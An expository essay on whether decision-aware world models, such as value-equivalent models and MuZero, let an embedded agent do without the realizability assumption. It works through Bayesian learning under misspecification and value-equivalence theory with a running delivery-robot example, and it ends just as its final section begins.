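# Whether decision-aware world models solve the non-realizability problem of embedded agents

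## Realizability and why an agent inside its world cannot assume it

A world model is the part of an artificial agent that predicts what will happen next, including the results of the agent's own actions. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn from reward, has many theorems about how well an agent with a world model will eventually do. Several of the strongest assume realizability, which means that the true world is among the models the agent can represent. An embedded agent is part of the world it models and acts on. It has trouble meeting this assumption because a complete model of its world would have to include the agent itself along with everything around it.

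A decision-aware model is trained to be accurate about the quantities that matter for choosing actions and is allowed to be wrong about the rest, so perhaps an agent doesn't need a complete model. Whether this solves the non-realizability problem depends on which guarantee we want to recover, and the guarantees are easier to tell apart in a small example.

### A robot with a battery

The usual mathematical description of an agent's problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action in each state, a reward and a probability distribution over the next state. For example, a delivery robot might have a battery that is either full or low. If the robot delivers with a full battery, it earns a reward of 1, and the battery is equally likely to be full or low at the next step. If it delivers with a low battery, it moves slowly, earns 0.3,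 and the battery stays low. If it recharges, it earns nothing and has a full battery at the next step.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The recharging policy delivers when the battery is full and recharges when it is low. The always-deliver policy never recharges. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected discounted sum of future rewards under that policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, so that a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much, the values of the recharging policy satisfy two equations:

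V(full) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.5 × V(full) + 0.5 × V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(full)

The solution is V(full) ≈ 6.90 and V(low) ≈ 6.21. Always delivering gives 4.27 and 3.00, so recharging is better from either state, and no other policy beats it.

The right-hand sides of the two equations define the policy's Bellman operator. It takes any guess v at the values and returns a new guess, which is the reward now plus the discounted guess at the next state:

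(Tv)(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × Σ P(s′ | s) × v(s′)

Here r(s) and P(s′ | s) are the reward and the next-state probabilities under the policy, and the sum runs over the next states s′. If the initial guess is zero for both states, applying the operator once gives 1 for full and 0 for low. A second application gives 1.45 and 0.90, a third gives 2.06 and 1.31, and further applications converge on the true values, 6.90 and 6.21, which are the only values that the operator leaves unchanged.

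Regret is the gap between the reward a reference policy would have earned and the reward the agent earned. A robot that starts with a low battery and keeps delivering slowly for thirty steps earns 9. The recharging policy would have earned about 19.6 on average, so the regret is about 10.6, and it grows by roughly 0.37 with each further step of slow delivery. Any learner has some regret because it has to find things out, so theorists ask whether the regret per step shrinks toward zero.

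The robot does not know that its battery survives half of all deliveries. It has a model class (or hypothesis class), the set of models of the environment that it can represent and choose among. Suppose the class has two models, which match the true process except that a full battery survives a delivery with probability 0.4 in one and 0.6 in the other. The recharging policy has values of 6.49 and 5.84 in the 0.4 model, and 7.35 and 6.62 in the 0.6 model. All four values are wrong, but the recharging policy is still the best one in both models.

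### What Bayesian learning guarantees when the true world is in the class

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is in the agent's model class. A Bayesian agent gives each model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule, so for such an agent the assumption also requires the true model to have a prior probability above zero.

The "grain of truth" condition comes from game theory. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players of an infinitely repeated game who begin with beliefs about one another's strategies. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, Bayesian updating leads in the long run to accurate prediction of play. Many writers now use "grain of truth" and "realizability" for the same thing, but Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary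 Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, define a weaker condition. It requires every event with positive probability in the true environment to have positive probability under the agent's mixture, which is the average of all its models weighted by their prior probabilities. (For games, they also require the agent's own best strategy to be in the class of strategies under consideration.) Suppose a battery is certain to survive its first delivery and survives each later one with probability 0.4. Neither of the robot's models describes this battery, but the robot's beliefs still contain a grain of truth, because the 0.4 model gives positive probability to everything the battery can do.

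Under these conditions Bayesian learning gives two kinds of guarantee, one of which concerns prediction. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) cites the merging-of-opinions theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, by which a realizable agent that keeps following the same policy will eventually make predictions that match what happens. This guarantee covers only the policy the agent follows, so a robot that never recharges may predict its slow deliveries perfectly and be wrong forever about what recharging would do.

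The other guarantee concerns action. Thompson sampling is a learning rule that draws one model at random from the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for that model for a while, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that, for any countable class that includes the true environment, the expected value of this rule converges to the best attainable value. The agent need not identify the true model, because its beliefs concentrate on models it cannot tell apart from the true one, and the best policies for those models are nearly best in the true environment too. The best attainable value is measured from the agent's current situation, so the theorem still holds for a robot that drove into a river while exploring and cannot get out.

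Learning can be fast when realizability holds. If the true 0.5 model is added to the robot's class and all three models have equal prior probability, the typical odds for 0.5 against 0.4 are around 700 million to one after 1,000 deliveries on a full battery.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

With the true model removed again, the robot has only two hypotheses, that the battery survives a delivery begun on a full charge with probability 0.4 or with probability 0.6. The true probability is 0.5. Each time the battery survives, the odds for 0.6 against 0.4 are multiplied by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each time it doesn't, they are divided by 1.5. The logarithm of the odds therefore moves up or down by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 with equal probability at each such delivery, so it is a random walk with no drift.

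After n tosses, the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails has a standard deviation of √n, which is 10 for 100 tosses. A difference of 10 gives odds of 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, in favor of one of two equally wrong hypotheses. Differences at least this large occur in about 37% of runs of 100 tosses.

More data makes this worse. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, analyzed this case under the name of the fair-coin paradox to explain why Bayesian methods give suspiciously high probabilities to evolutionary trees. They calculated that the probability of the 0.4 hypothesis lands between 0.01 and 0.99 in 27% of data sets with 1,000 tosses, but in only 0.9% with a million. In the limit, the agent becomes certain of 0.4 in half of all data sets and certain of 0.6 in the other half, although the tosses contain no information that favors either. Within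 a single endless run, the probability never settles. A driftless walk keeps coming back to zero, so a robot that works long enough will be nearly sure of 0.6, later nearly sure of 0.4, and so on without end.

The problem can also occur without an exact tie. Yang and Zhu broke the tie by comparing 0.42 with 0.6. The hypothesis 0.42 is less wrong, and the agent eventually favors it, but with 1,000 tosses the worse hypothesis still has a probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of data sets. The share of such data sets stays above 1% until past 11,000 tosses. A richer class of hypotheses may not help either. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports a result of Grünwald and Langford for an infinite-dimensional class of classifiers, in which the agent's beliefs stay concentrated on bad models forever, although which bad models they favor keeps changing.

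A hypothesis class that excludes the true environment sometimes does little harm, and Gelb uses two examples to show when it does and doesn't. An agent assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias and considers all biases equally likely. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the predicted probability of heads settles at one half, which is the best prediction possible within this class. If the coin instead gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the prediction never settles. At the end of each long run, the agent assigns a probability near two thirds to the outcome that just occurred, but that outcome will not occur at all in the next run, which is twice as long.

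Without realizability, a Bayesian agent still has one guarantee, which limits how much worse it can predict than any of its hypotheses. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this guarantee by treating each hypothesis as an expert and its probability as the agent's trust in it. A forecaster's total log loss is the sum of −ln of the probability it gave to each thing that happened. The Bayesian mixture assigns to any sequence of observations at least the prior probability of hypothesis h times the probability that h assigns to the sequence, so its total log loss can exceed that of h by at most ln(1/prior of h). For the robot with two equally likely hypotheses, the bound is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, however many deliveries it makes. Demski and Garrabrant warn that little else is guaranteed. The agent's probabilities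 may not match frequencies, and it may get averages, hidden variables and causal structure wrong.

### When the agent's choices decide what it learns

Since both of the robot's battery models lead to the recharging policy, switching between them does not reduce its reward. With other classes of wrong models, an agent does lose reward, because its actions determine which evidence it sees. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyzes an agent with two actions and two wrong models. After each action, the expected change in the log-odds between the models is the difference between their Kullback–Leibler divergences from the truth for that action, where the divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the model. Different actions can therefore move the log-odds in opposite directions.

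Suppose the robot chooses between a northern and a southern route and earns 1 whenever a customer is at home. The true probabilities are 0.5 in the north and 0.4 in the south. Under model A they are 0.8 and 0.4, and under model B they are 0.5 and 0.8, so each model is exactly right about one route and badly wrong about the other. The robot always takes the route with the higher expected reward under its current beliefs, which is north whenever the probability of A is above 3/7. Because B is right about the north, each trip there lowers the log-odds of A by 0.22 on average. Once the probability of A falls below 3/7, the robot goes south, where A is right and each trip raises its log-odds by 0.38 on average. The robot therefore keeps switching between the routes. In the long run these changes must balance, so about 63% of trips go north and 37% south. Compared with always going north, the robot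 loses about 0.037 per trip, or 37 rewards over 1,000 trips, and its regret keeps growing at that rate for as long as it works.

The log-loss bound holds throughout. On the trips it makes, the robot predicts almost as well as the better of its two models, but it still acts worse than it would if it stuck to model A.

### Why an embedded agent cannot assume realizability

The designer of an ordinary learner can respond to all this by enlarging the class. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an embedded agent has this option. Their longer survey of the subject, *Embedded Agency* (2019), contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, affects it only through a controller, and can hold every game he might be playing in his mind. Emmy is playing real life, which includes her.

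Emmy can't assume realizability for two separate reasons, and the first is size. The world contains Emmy and much else, so a model of it in every detail would need a part as big as Emmy just to represent her. "An agent can't fit inside its own head," as Demski and Garrabrant put it. They contrast her with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which has a prior over all computable environments. The optimality results for AIXI's actions can assume realizability because AIXI is uncomputable and so far larger than anything it has to model.

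The other difficulty is self-reference, which would arise even in a tiny world. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker who wants to draw the final route of a road under construction, while the construction crew sees the map and deliberately builds a different route. No map can be accurate, however much paper the mapmaker has. An agent can make its own model wrong in the same way. Suppose the robot has a complete model of its world, including itself, and uses it to predict whether it will deliver or recharge. If the robot always does the opposite, the model is wrong whichever it predicts. The same contradiction arises without such a rule when two rock-paper-scissors players both want to win and can both predict each other better than chance.

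Gelb calls the limits of self-modeling irreflexivity. She argues that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis with greater computational complexity than its own. If the agent is part of the environment, the environment is more complex than the agent, so the agent cannot specify an exact hypothesis about it. Gelb applies the same limit to two agents, Omega and Bob, who cannot both model each other perfectly. Bob's model of Omega would have to include Omega's model of Bob, which would give Bob a perfect model of himself.

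Put this way, irreflexivity is a limit on resources rather than a logical contradiction. But if the robot could always work out its next action before acting, it could also adopt the contrary rule of doing the opposite, which would make the forecast false. So an agent that is free to act on its forecasts however it likes cannot have a perfect forecast of its own action before it acts. An agent that never looks at such forecasts, or always conforms to them, avoids the contradiction but still needs the resources to compute them.

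A commenter on Gelb's post questioned whether learning needs exact simulation. Suppose that an unknown function labels each graph with either the size of its largest clique (a set of points that are all joined to one another) or the size of its largest independent set (a set of points none of which are joined). Both are infeasible to compute for large graphs in general, but a learner that can choose its questions can tell which function it faces by asking about a graph of n points with every pair joined. The label is n in the first case and 1 in the second. A reply in the thread accepted the example but called it contrived. To be useful here, a hypothesis class must be one that a designer can write down without already knowing the answer and that the agent can learn, and it must contain an exact description of the real universe. The replier thought it extremely implausible that any class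 meets all these requirements. That seems right, but it is a judgment about our universe, and the example shows that it is not a theorem.

Randomizing is a known way to avoid the contradiction. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that have access to that same oracle, and it can answer at random. Wyeth and colleagues describe a machine, taken from earlier work, that asks the oracle which of two symbols it is more likely to print and then prints the other one. If the oracle picks each answer with probability one half, the machine prints each symbol half of the time, and the answer is consistent. Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses of Bayesian players with beliefs over the class. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already established a similar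 property for a class of environments, so that a Bayesian agent can have a grain of truth about a world that contains other Bayesian agents as powerful as itself.

Self-reference alone, then, does not make realizability impossible, but this way of achieving it requires an oracle that is only limit-computable. A program can approximate the oracle's answers ever more closely but cannot compute how close it has come. Demski and Garrabrant add that these models assume agents with unlimited processing power, which an embedded agent does not have.

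### Does a part need a smaller description than the whole?

One objection to the argument from size is that a part can take as long to describe as the whole, or longer. Suppose a world consists of a thousand copies of the robot's program on a grid, under a few simple rules. A complete description of that world is the robot's program plus a few lines. Since a program can reproduce its own text (such a program is called a quine), the robot can hold the complete description of a world a thousand times its size. If a shorter program behaves identically to the robot's, an exact model of the whole world could even take up less space than the robot does. So being inside the world does not by itself prevent an agent from containing an exact model of it.

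This objection is correct, and Demski and Garrabrant concede much of it. They write that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very approximately. The objection applies only to the argument from size, not to the one from self-reference, since an agent with a short and exact description of the world can still do the opposite of whatever it derives from that description.

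It also leaves part of the argument from size standing. Bayes' rule requires the probability that each hypothesis gives to each observation. A robot that holds the thousand-copy description but tries to forecast by running it must run a thousand robots, each of which is trying to run a thousand robots. The true model is in the robot's class, in the sense that the text is in memory, but the robot cannot use it to score a single observation. An embedded agent lacks a true model that it can evaluate in time. For the physical world, there is also no known short description, if one exists at all.

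### Four demands on a model class

These arguments count against one requirement, that the agent's model class contain the true world. The agent's models could be good enough in at least three other senses.

1. The class contains the true world.
2. The class contains a model with the right values.
3. The class contains a model that leads to a good policy.
4. The agent does nearly as well as the best member of the class.

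The robot's original class has two models, with survival probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Neither is the true world or has the right values, but both lead to the best policy. Suppose we add a third model, in which a full battery never runs down and each delivery on a full battery earns 0.69. This model predicts both the battery and the reward incorrectly, but it gives the recharging policy a value of 0.69/0.1 = 6.9 from a full battery and 6.21 from a low one, which match the true values to within rounding. The class still lacks the true world, but it now contains a model with the right values, at least for that policy. Value equivalence is the formal theory of such models.

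A class that contains the true world also contains a model with the right values, and a model with the right values for every policy leads to a good policy. The robot's classes show that a class can contain a model with the right values without containing the true world, and that a model can lead to a good policy without having the right values for every policy. This makes decision-aware models attractive to someone worried about embedded agents, because an agent that cannot have the true world in its class may still have a model that leads to a good policy.

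Doing nearly as well as the best model in the class is a different kind of requirement, because it concerns how the agent uses its class and compares the agent only with models in that class. If every model in the class makes slow delivery look better than recharging, a robot can match the best of them and still earn 0.3 a step where 0.67 was possible. The opposite can also happen. In the example with two delivery routes, the class contains a model that leads to the best policy, always going north, but the Bayesian robot never settles on it. Bayes' rule ensures that the agent does nearly as well as the best model on log loss, without assuming realizability, but it doesn't ensure this for reward, which the robot is meant to maximize.

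## Value equivalence: what a decision-aware model has to get right

A model can give the right values and be wrong about almost everything else, as the example of the robot's permanently full battery showed. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) turns this observation into a definition. A planner that works by estimating values uses a model only to compute Bellman updates, so two models that produce the same updates will lead it to the same policy, whatever else they predict.

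### Sorting models by policies and functions

In this theory a model is a pair m = (r, p) of rewards and transition probabilities. Let Π be a set of policies, and let 𝒱 be a set of functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. A model m̃ is value equivalent to the environment with respect to Π and 𝒱 if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every policy π in Π and every function v in 𝒱

Here T_π and T̃_π are the Bellman operators of π in the environment and in the model, respectively. The set of policies and the set of functions 𝒱 together describe what the model will be used for. The functions in 𝒱 are value estimates that a planner might start from or compute along the way, so they need not be the true values of any policy.

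The delivery robot shows how the sorting works. Delivering on a full battery really earns 1, and the battery survives with probability 0.5. Suppose a model has a reward r̃ and a survival probability p̃ instead. Setting the model's Bellman update equal to the true one, and cancelling what the two sides share, leaves one equation:

r̃ + 0.9 × p̃ × d = 1 + 0.45 × d, where d = v(full) − v(low)

If 𝒱 contains only the recharging policy's own value function, d is about 0.69 and the solutions form a line. This line includes the true model (reward 1, survival 0.5), a model whose battery is always full (reward 0.69, survival 1), and one in which each delivery earns 1.06 and the battery survives only 40% of them. All of these models are equivalent for this choice of Π and 𝒱.

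We can add a second function, which is 1 when the battery is full and 0 when it is low. For this function d = 1, and the model with a permanently full battery gives an update of 1.59, while the true update is 1.45. The function's equation is a different line, which crosses the first only at the true reward and the true probability.

The robot's original two models, with survival probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, fail the value-equivalence test for every function that assigns different values to the two battery states. Both models still lead to the best policy, so good planning does not require value equivalence.

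### How quickly the equivalent models run out

ℳ(Π, 𝒱) denotes the set of models in a class ℳ that are value equivalent to the environment with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies to Π or functions to 𝒱 can remove models from this set but never add any. If ℳ contains the true model, that model always stays in the set. When Π contains all policies and 𝒱 contains all functions, the set contains only the true model, or is empty if ℳ lacks it. This is because the function that is zero everywhere isolates the reward, and a function that is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere then isolates the probability of landing in that state.

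If an embedded agent's model class leaves out the true world, no model in the class is value equivalent to that world for all policies and all functions. Value equivalence can therefore help the agent only if the set of policies Π and the set of functions 𝒱 stay small, and relatively few tests are enough to cover all policies and functions. When the rewards are known, a model that passes for two functions also passes for every weighted sum of them, because expectation is linear. The same holds for policies, which can be mixed separately in each state. The robot has two actions, so a model that passes for "always deliver" and "always recharge" passes for every policy the robot could follow.

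Grimm and colleagues also put a number on the rate of shrinkage. Suppose the rewards are known, Π contains m policies that are linearly independent in every state, and 𝒱 contains k linearly independent functions. The dimension of the set of equivalent transition models, which is roughly how many numbers one can still choose freely, is then at most

|S| × (|S| × |A| − m × k)

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With four states, two actions and two policies (always the first action, always the second), this is 4 × (8 − 2k).

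| Functions in 𝒱 (k) | Upper bound on free numbers | Actually free, if each function picks out one state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first row of the bound excludes no models. A model has to supply four probabilities for each of the eight combinations of a state and an action. The four must sum to 1, so only three are free, and an unrestricted model has 24 free numbers. The bound is loose because it ignores this constraint. A function that is 1 in the first state and 0 elsewhere fixes the probability of landing in the first state for all eight combinations, which leaves 16 free numbers. Three such functions, each for a different state, determine the model completely, because the fourth probability follows from the other three.

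If Π contains only one of the two policies, half of the model stays unconstrained no matter how many functions we add, because the constraints don't cover the action that policy never takes.

### How maximum likelihood can miss an equivalent model

The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which selects the model in the class that makes the observed transitions most probable. Grimm and colleagues prove that this method can fail to select a value-equivalent model even when the class contains one. Their example has three states. From states 2 and 3 the agent always moves to state 1, and every transition into state 1, including staying there, earns a reward of 1. The agent's choice between two actions, a and b, matters only in state 1. Leaving state 1 delays the next reward by a step, so the better action is the one more likely to stay.

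Each model in the class has one adjustable number θ per action. The probabilities of moving from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3 are (1 − θ)/2, θ and (1 − θ)/2, so moves to states 1 and 3 are always equally likely. The table uses an environment for which this class contains an equivalent model.

| | Action a: chances of states 1, 2, 3 | Action b: chances of states 1, 2, 3 | Action the planner picks |
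|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | b |
| Value equivalence | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |

The maximum-likelihood model assigns the correct probability to state 2 and splits the rest evenly, which makes action a look worse than it is. The equivalent model never predicts a move to state 2 under action a, although this happens 40% of the time. This error is harmless because states 2 and 3 have the same value. With a discount factor of 0.9, following the equivalent model from state 1 yields a value of 6.55, compared with 6.10 for the maximum-likelihood model.

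A single test function, equal to 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, was enough here. If a guess gives states 2 and 3 the same value, so does its Bellman update under any policy. A planner that starts from such a guess therefore never needs the model to distinguish the two states. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that if a family of functions is closed under Bellman updates, a planner that starts inside the family reaches the true optimal values in any model that is equivalent for the family and for all policies.

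In Grimm and colleagues' own numbers, action a stays in state 1 with probability 0.6. The closest any model in the class can get is 0.5, which is still enough for the planner to choose a. Maximum likelihood again gives 0.3, so the planner chooses b, which is worth 6.10, while a is worth 7.06.

The model class in this example is contrived, and the advantage depends on the class being too small to contain the true model. If the class contained the true model, maximum likelihood would find it given enough data about every action, and a planner using that model would also choose well.

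### The 2020 experiments

Grimm and colleagues tested the idea by deliberately limiting the size of the models. They used three small, standard problems. Four rooms is a grid of 68 squares in which moves go in the intended direction 90% of the time and one corner square gives a reward. In Catch, which has 250 states, the agent slides a paddle under a falling ball. In cart-pole, which has continuous states, the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright.

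In each problem they collected a million transitions with a policy that chose actions at random, then fitted one model by maximum likelihood and another by the value-equivalence loss. This loss adds up the differences between the two sides of the definition over the chosen policies and functions. (It is a value-aware loss. Amir-massoud Farahmand and others had earlier proposed a version that penalizes the worst function in the set.) They then planned in each model and measured how well the resulting policy did in the real problem, over 30 runs.

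In the two problems with finitely many states, Grimm and colleagues limited the rank of the transition tables. At rank k, the next-state distribution for every state has to be a mixture of the same k distributions. A full table for four rooms has 68 × 68 = 4,624 entries per action, and the two smaller tables that replace it at rank 10 would have a total of 1,360. For cart-pole, they limited the rank of the layers in a neural network and fitted the conventional model by minimizing its squared error in predicting the next state.

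The value-equivalent models led to better policies across the comparisons, and the gap was widest where the limits were tightest. One set of comparisons favored value equivalence because 𝒱 consisted of the true value functions of randomly generated policies, which Grimm and colleagues computed from the environment itself. A real learner does not have these functions, and the maximum-likelihood model did not use them.

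The other comparisons are fairer. For catch, the functions came from grouping similar states into clusters, and for cart-pole they were five randomly initialized neural networks, replaced at every training step. The value-equivalent models still did better, sometimes by a large margin. These results support the claim that a limited model does better when its errors fall where they don't matter. But the problems were small and the data came from a random policy, so the results don't show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

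### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 definition leaves the designer to choose 𝒱. If 𝒱 is too small, the planner may need an update that the model gets wrong. If it is too large, no model is left except the true one. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed this choice. They compare the model and the environment after k Bellman updates in a row instead of one. As k grows, the initial guess matters less and less, since its contribution shrinks by the discount factor at each step, and in the limit only the policy's value function is left. A model is proper value equivalent with respect to Π if it belongs to

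ℳ^∞(Π) = { m̃ in ℳ : ṽ_π = v_π for every policy π in Π }

where v_π is the value function of π in the environment and ṽ_π its value function in the model. An equivalent test uses one update per policy: applying the model's Bellman operator for π to v_π must leave v_π unchanged. The permanently full battery passes for the recharging policy, since 0.69 + 0.9 × 6.90 = 6.90. It fails the original test for the function that is zero everywhere, where its update is 0.69 and the true one is 1.

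The test is weaker because it checks each policy on only one function, the policy's own value function, so many models can pass even when Π contains every policy. Suppose a robot drives around a loop of four stops, earns 1 each time it leaves the first stop, and has no other action. Only one policy exists, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the values of the four stops are 2.91, 2.12, 2.36 and 2.62. A model in which the robot never moves gives the same values if the robot earns a tenth of the current stop's value at each step, which is 0.29 at the first stop. Any other transition probabilities can also give these values if the model's reward at each stop is chosen to fit them. The test therefore leaves 12 of the 16 free numbers in a model of the loop undetermined, while the original definition with all functions leaves none.

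Grimm and colleagues write that several models generally have the right values for all policies, but how many depends on the environment. In the battery example, both the recharging policy and the always-deliver policy deliver on a full battery. The difference in value between a full and a low battery is 0.69 under the first policy and 1.27 under the second. Each policy's values are consistent with a line of possible pairs of reward and survival probability, and the two lines cross only at the true pair. The same argument applies to the robot's other choices, so only the true model has the right values for all of its policies. The same is true of any finite problem where the choice of action in each state affects value, whatever the agent does in the other states. More than one model remains where some choices make no difference, as at the stops on the loop or in states 2 and 3 of the earlier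 example.

If a model has the right values for all policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. Let π̃ be an optimal policy in the model and π* an optimal policy in the environment. In the model, π̃ is worth at least as much as π* from every state. Because the model has the right values for both policies, the same is true in the environment, so π̃ is optimal there too.

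Grimm and colleagues add that a model only has to be right about the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. One of these is always optimal, and the set of models that are right about them can be larger than the set that are right about all policies. Without further information, we cannot safely leave out any deterministic policy, because the model may be wrong about it and it may be the only optimal one.

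Grimm and colleagues tested the second result on the four rooms grid with the same kind of rank limit as in 2020. As the limit tightened, models trained on the values of deterministic policies led to better plans than models trained on the values of all policies. In one model trained on the values of all policies, the agent often moves diagonally, which the real grid forbids. Direction matters on nearly every square, so a model that matched those values exactly would not allow such moves. The trained model probably matched them only approximately. Grimm and colleagues list the role of approximation among their theory's open questions.

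### What a model can leave out

A model can be wrong about details that have no effect on value. Suppose the state has two parts, x and y, and the value of every policy in Π depends on x alone. Then the model needs the right dynamics for x but can give y any dynamics. The proof takes, for each possible y₀, a model in which x behaves as it really does and y jumps to y₀ at every step. All of these models have the right values for the policies in Π. The original definition with all functions excludes each of them, unless y really does always jump to y₀. This is because the model gives the wrong expected next value for the function that is 0 when y = y₀ and 1 otherwise.

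If the delivery robot can also see an advertising screen with 20 lamps, each on or off, the state is the battery level x together with the picture y on the screen. The screen can show 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 pictures, so with two battery levels there are 2,097,152 states. A complete table of transition probabilities for two actions has about 8.8 trillion entries, or 35 terabytes at four bytes each. A table for the battery alone has eight entries, or 32 bytes. The robot can use the small table, assume the screen is always dark, and still have the right value for every policy that ignores the screen.

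The saving is smaller than this comparison implies if the screen is simple. If each lamp switches independently with a fixed probability, an accurate model of the whole screen needs only 20 numbers. The saving is real when y has no short description, for instance when the screen shows the news.

The condition on Π also matters, because a policy can respond to the screen even though the screen doesn't affect the battery or the rewards. Suppose the first lamp is lit at random half of the time, and the robot recharges a low battery only when the lamp is lit. From a full battery, this policy is worth 6.18 in the real environment but 4.27 in the model with a permanently dark screen, where the robot never recharges. So value equivalence leaves the dynamics of y unconstrained only if Π excludes policies that depend on y. Excluding them does no harm in this example, because some optimal policy ignores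 the screen and the model is right about the battery and the rewards, so no policy that depends on the screen can appear better than the optimum. In general, though, we need some basis for choosing Π.

### MuZero

Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind developed MuZero, the best-known agent whose model resembles a value-equivalent one. It reached state-of-the-art results in Go, chess and Atari games. Its model consists of three functions, all neural networks.

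- The representation function turns the agent's observations into a list of numbers, the latent state.
- The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state.
- The prediction function takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value.

To choose a move, MuZero computes a latent state for the current situation and runs Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and explores the promising branches most. The search runs entirely on latent states. The dynamics function predicts each next state and reward, and the prediction function suggests actions and estimates the value at the end of each branch. The share of the search spent on each action gives an improved policy, which the agent uses to choose its move.

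Training starts from a recorded stretch of play. The representation function encodes the first observation, and the dynamics function then steps forward through the actions the agent took, without using any later observations. At each step the training objective adds three losses. The reward loss compares the predicted reward with the reward the agent received. The value loss compares the predicted value with a target made of the next n real rewards plus the discounted value the search assigned to the situation n steps later. The policy loss compares the predicted policy with the improved policy the search produced at that step.

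Suppose the robot trains this way with n = 2, follows the recharging policy, and delivers on a full battery. If the battery runs down, the robot recharges next, and the value target is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 6.90 ≈ 6.59. If the battery doesn't run down, the robot delivers again, and the target averages 7.21. The two cases are equally likely, so the targets average to the correct value of 6.90.

None of MuZero's losses compares a latent state with an observation, so the model doesn't have to predict what the advertising screen will show, or anything else irrelevant to rewards, values or the search's choices. Two situations that differ only in the screen can have the same latent state, though the losses don't require this.

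In 2020 Grimm and colleagues conjectured that value equivalence explains the success of MuZero and several earlier agents, including the Predictron and Value Prediction Networks. Their 2021 paper gives a derivation for a simplified MuZero that drops the policy loss, uses squared errors for rewards and values, and replaces the search's value estimates with the network's own. If the errors in the value estimates satisfy a smoothness assumption, the squared error in proper value equivalence for the policy that generated the data is at most a constant times this simplified loss. Reducing the loss therefore lowers an upper bound on that error. In a random environment the loss can't reach zero, because the same prediction can face different targets, such as 6.59 and 7.21, and can't match both. Such losses also have other flaws.

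The optimality theorem requires the model to cover every deterministic policy, so covering one falls far short. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing past policies with their estimated values and adding a loss that trains the model to be right about those policies too. On 57 Atari games, using 500 million frames of play, the modified MuZero had a higher median score relative to human players than an unmodified one, an improvement they call small but significant. They used a version of MuZero that learns only from its current play, and they note that versions that replay old games may already get some of the same benefit.

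### Decision-aware agents in 2025 and 2026

Models that predict observations remain strong competitors to decision-aware models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts MuZero with the Dreamer agents, which train a world model to reconstruct observations and predict rewards, then train a policy on trajectories that the model generates. DreamerV3, published in 2025, uses one configuration for more than 150 tasks and learned to obtain a diamond in Minecraft from scratch. The training objective for its world model does not use the values that the agent later computes from the model.

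Other recent agents lie between Dreamer and MuZero. TD-MPC2 plans with a latent model that it learns without reconstructing observations. Unlike MuZero, it also trains that model to predict its own next latent state. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (Acharjee and Ravindran, 2026) keeps this kind of training but drops planning. Its agent, Unified Latent Dynamics (ULD), encodes each state-action pair as a vector, and the value should be roughly linear in that vector. A linear model predicts the reward, the end of the episode and the next state's encoding a few steps ahead, and the resulting errors train the encoder. Separate value and policy networks use the encodings.

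The argument for dropping planning starts from a result about the linear case. If values are weighted sums of the encodings, learning the weights directly from experience gives the same result as fitting linear predictions of the reward and the next encoding and adding up the discounted rewards they imply. The error in the resulting values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a sum of the errors in predicting rewards and encodings, where γ is the discount factor, so at γ = 0.99 the bound is 100 times that sum. ULD changes the training targets for stability, which breaks the exact linear relationship, and Acharjee and Ravindran use a nonlinear value network to compensate.

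ULD used the same hyperparameters in all 80 test environments. The scores below are relative to TD3, a standard algorithm that learns without a model.

| Group of environments | ULD | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (Gym) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Control from body readings | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Control from images | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Atari | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

ULD scored above DreamerV3 in three of the four groups and above TD-MPC2 in all four, although by only 0.01 in one. Acharjee and Ravindran suggest that the main benefit of learning a model may come from the features the agent acquires while learning it, not from planning with it. Their comparison is consistent with this but doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the three agents also differ in many other ways.

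## The argument that decision-aware models remove the need for realizability

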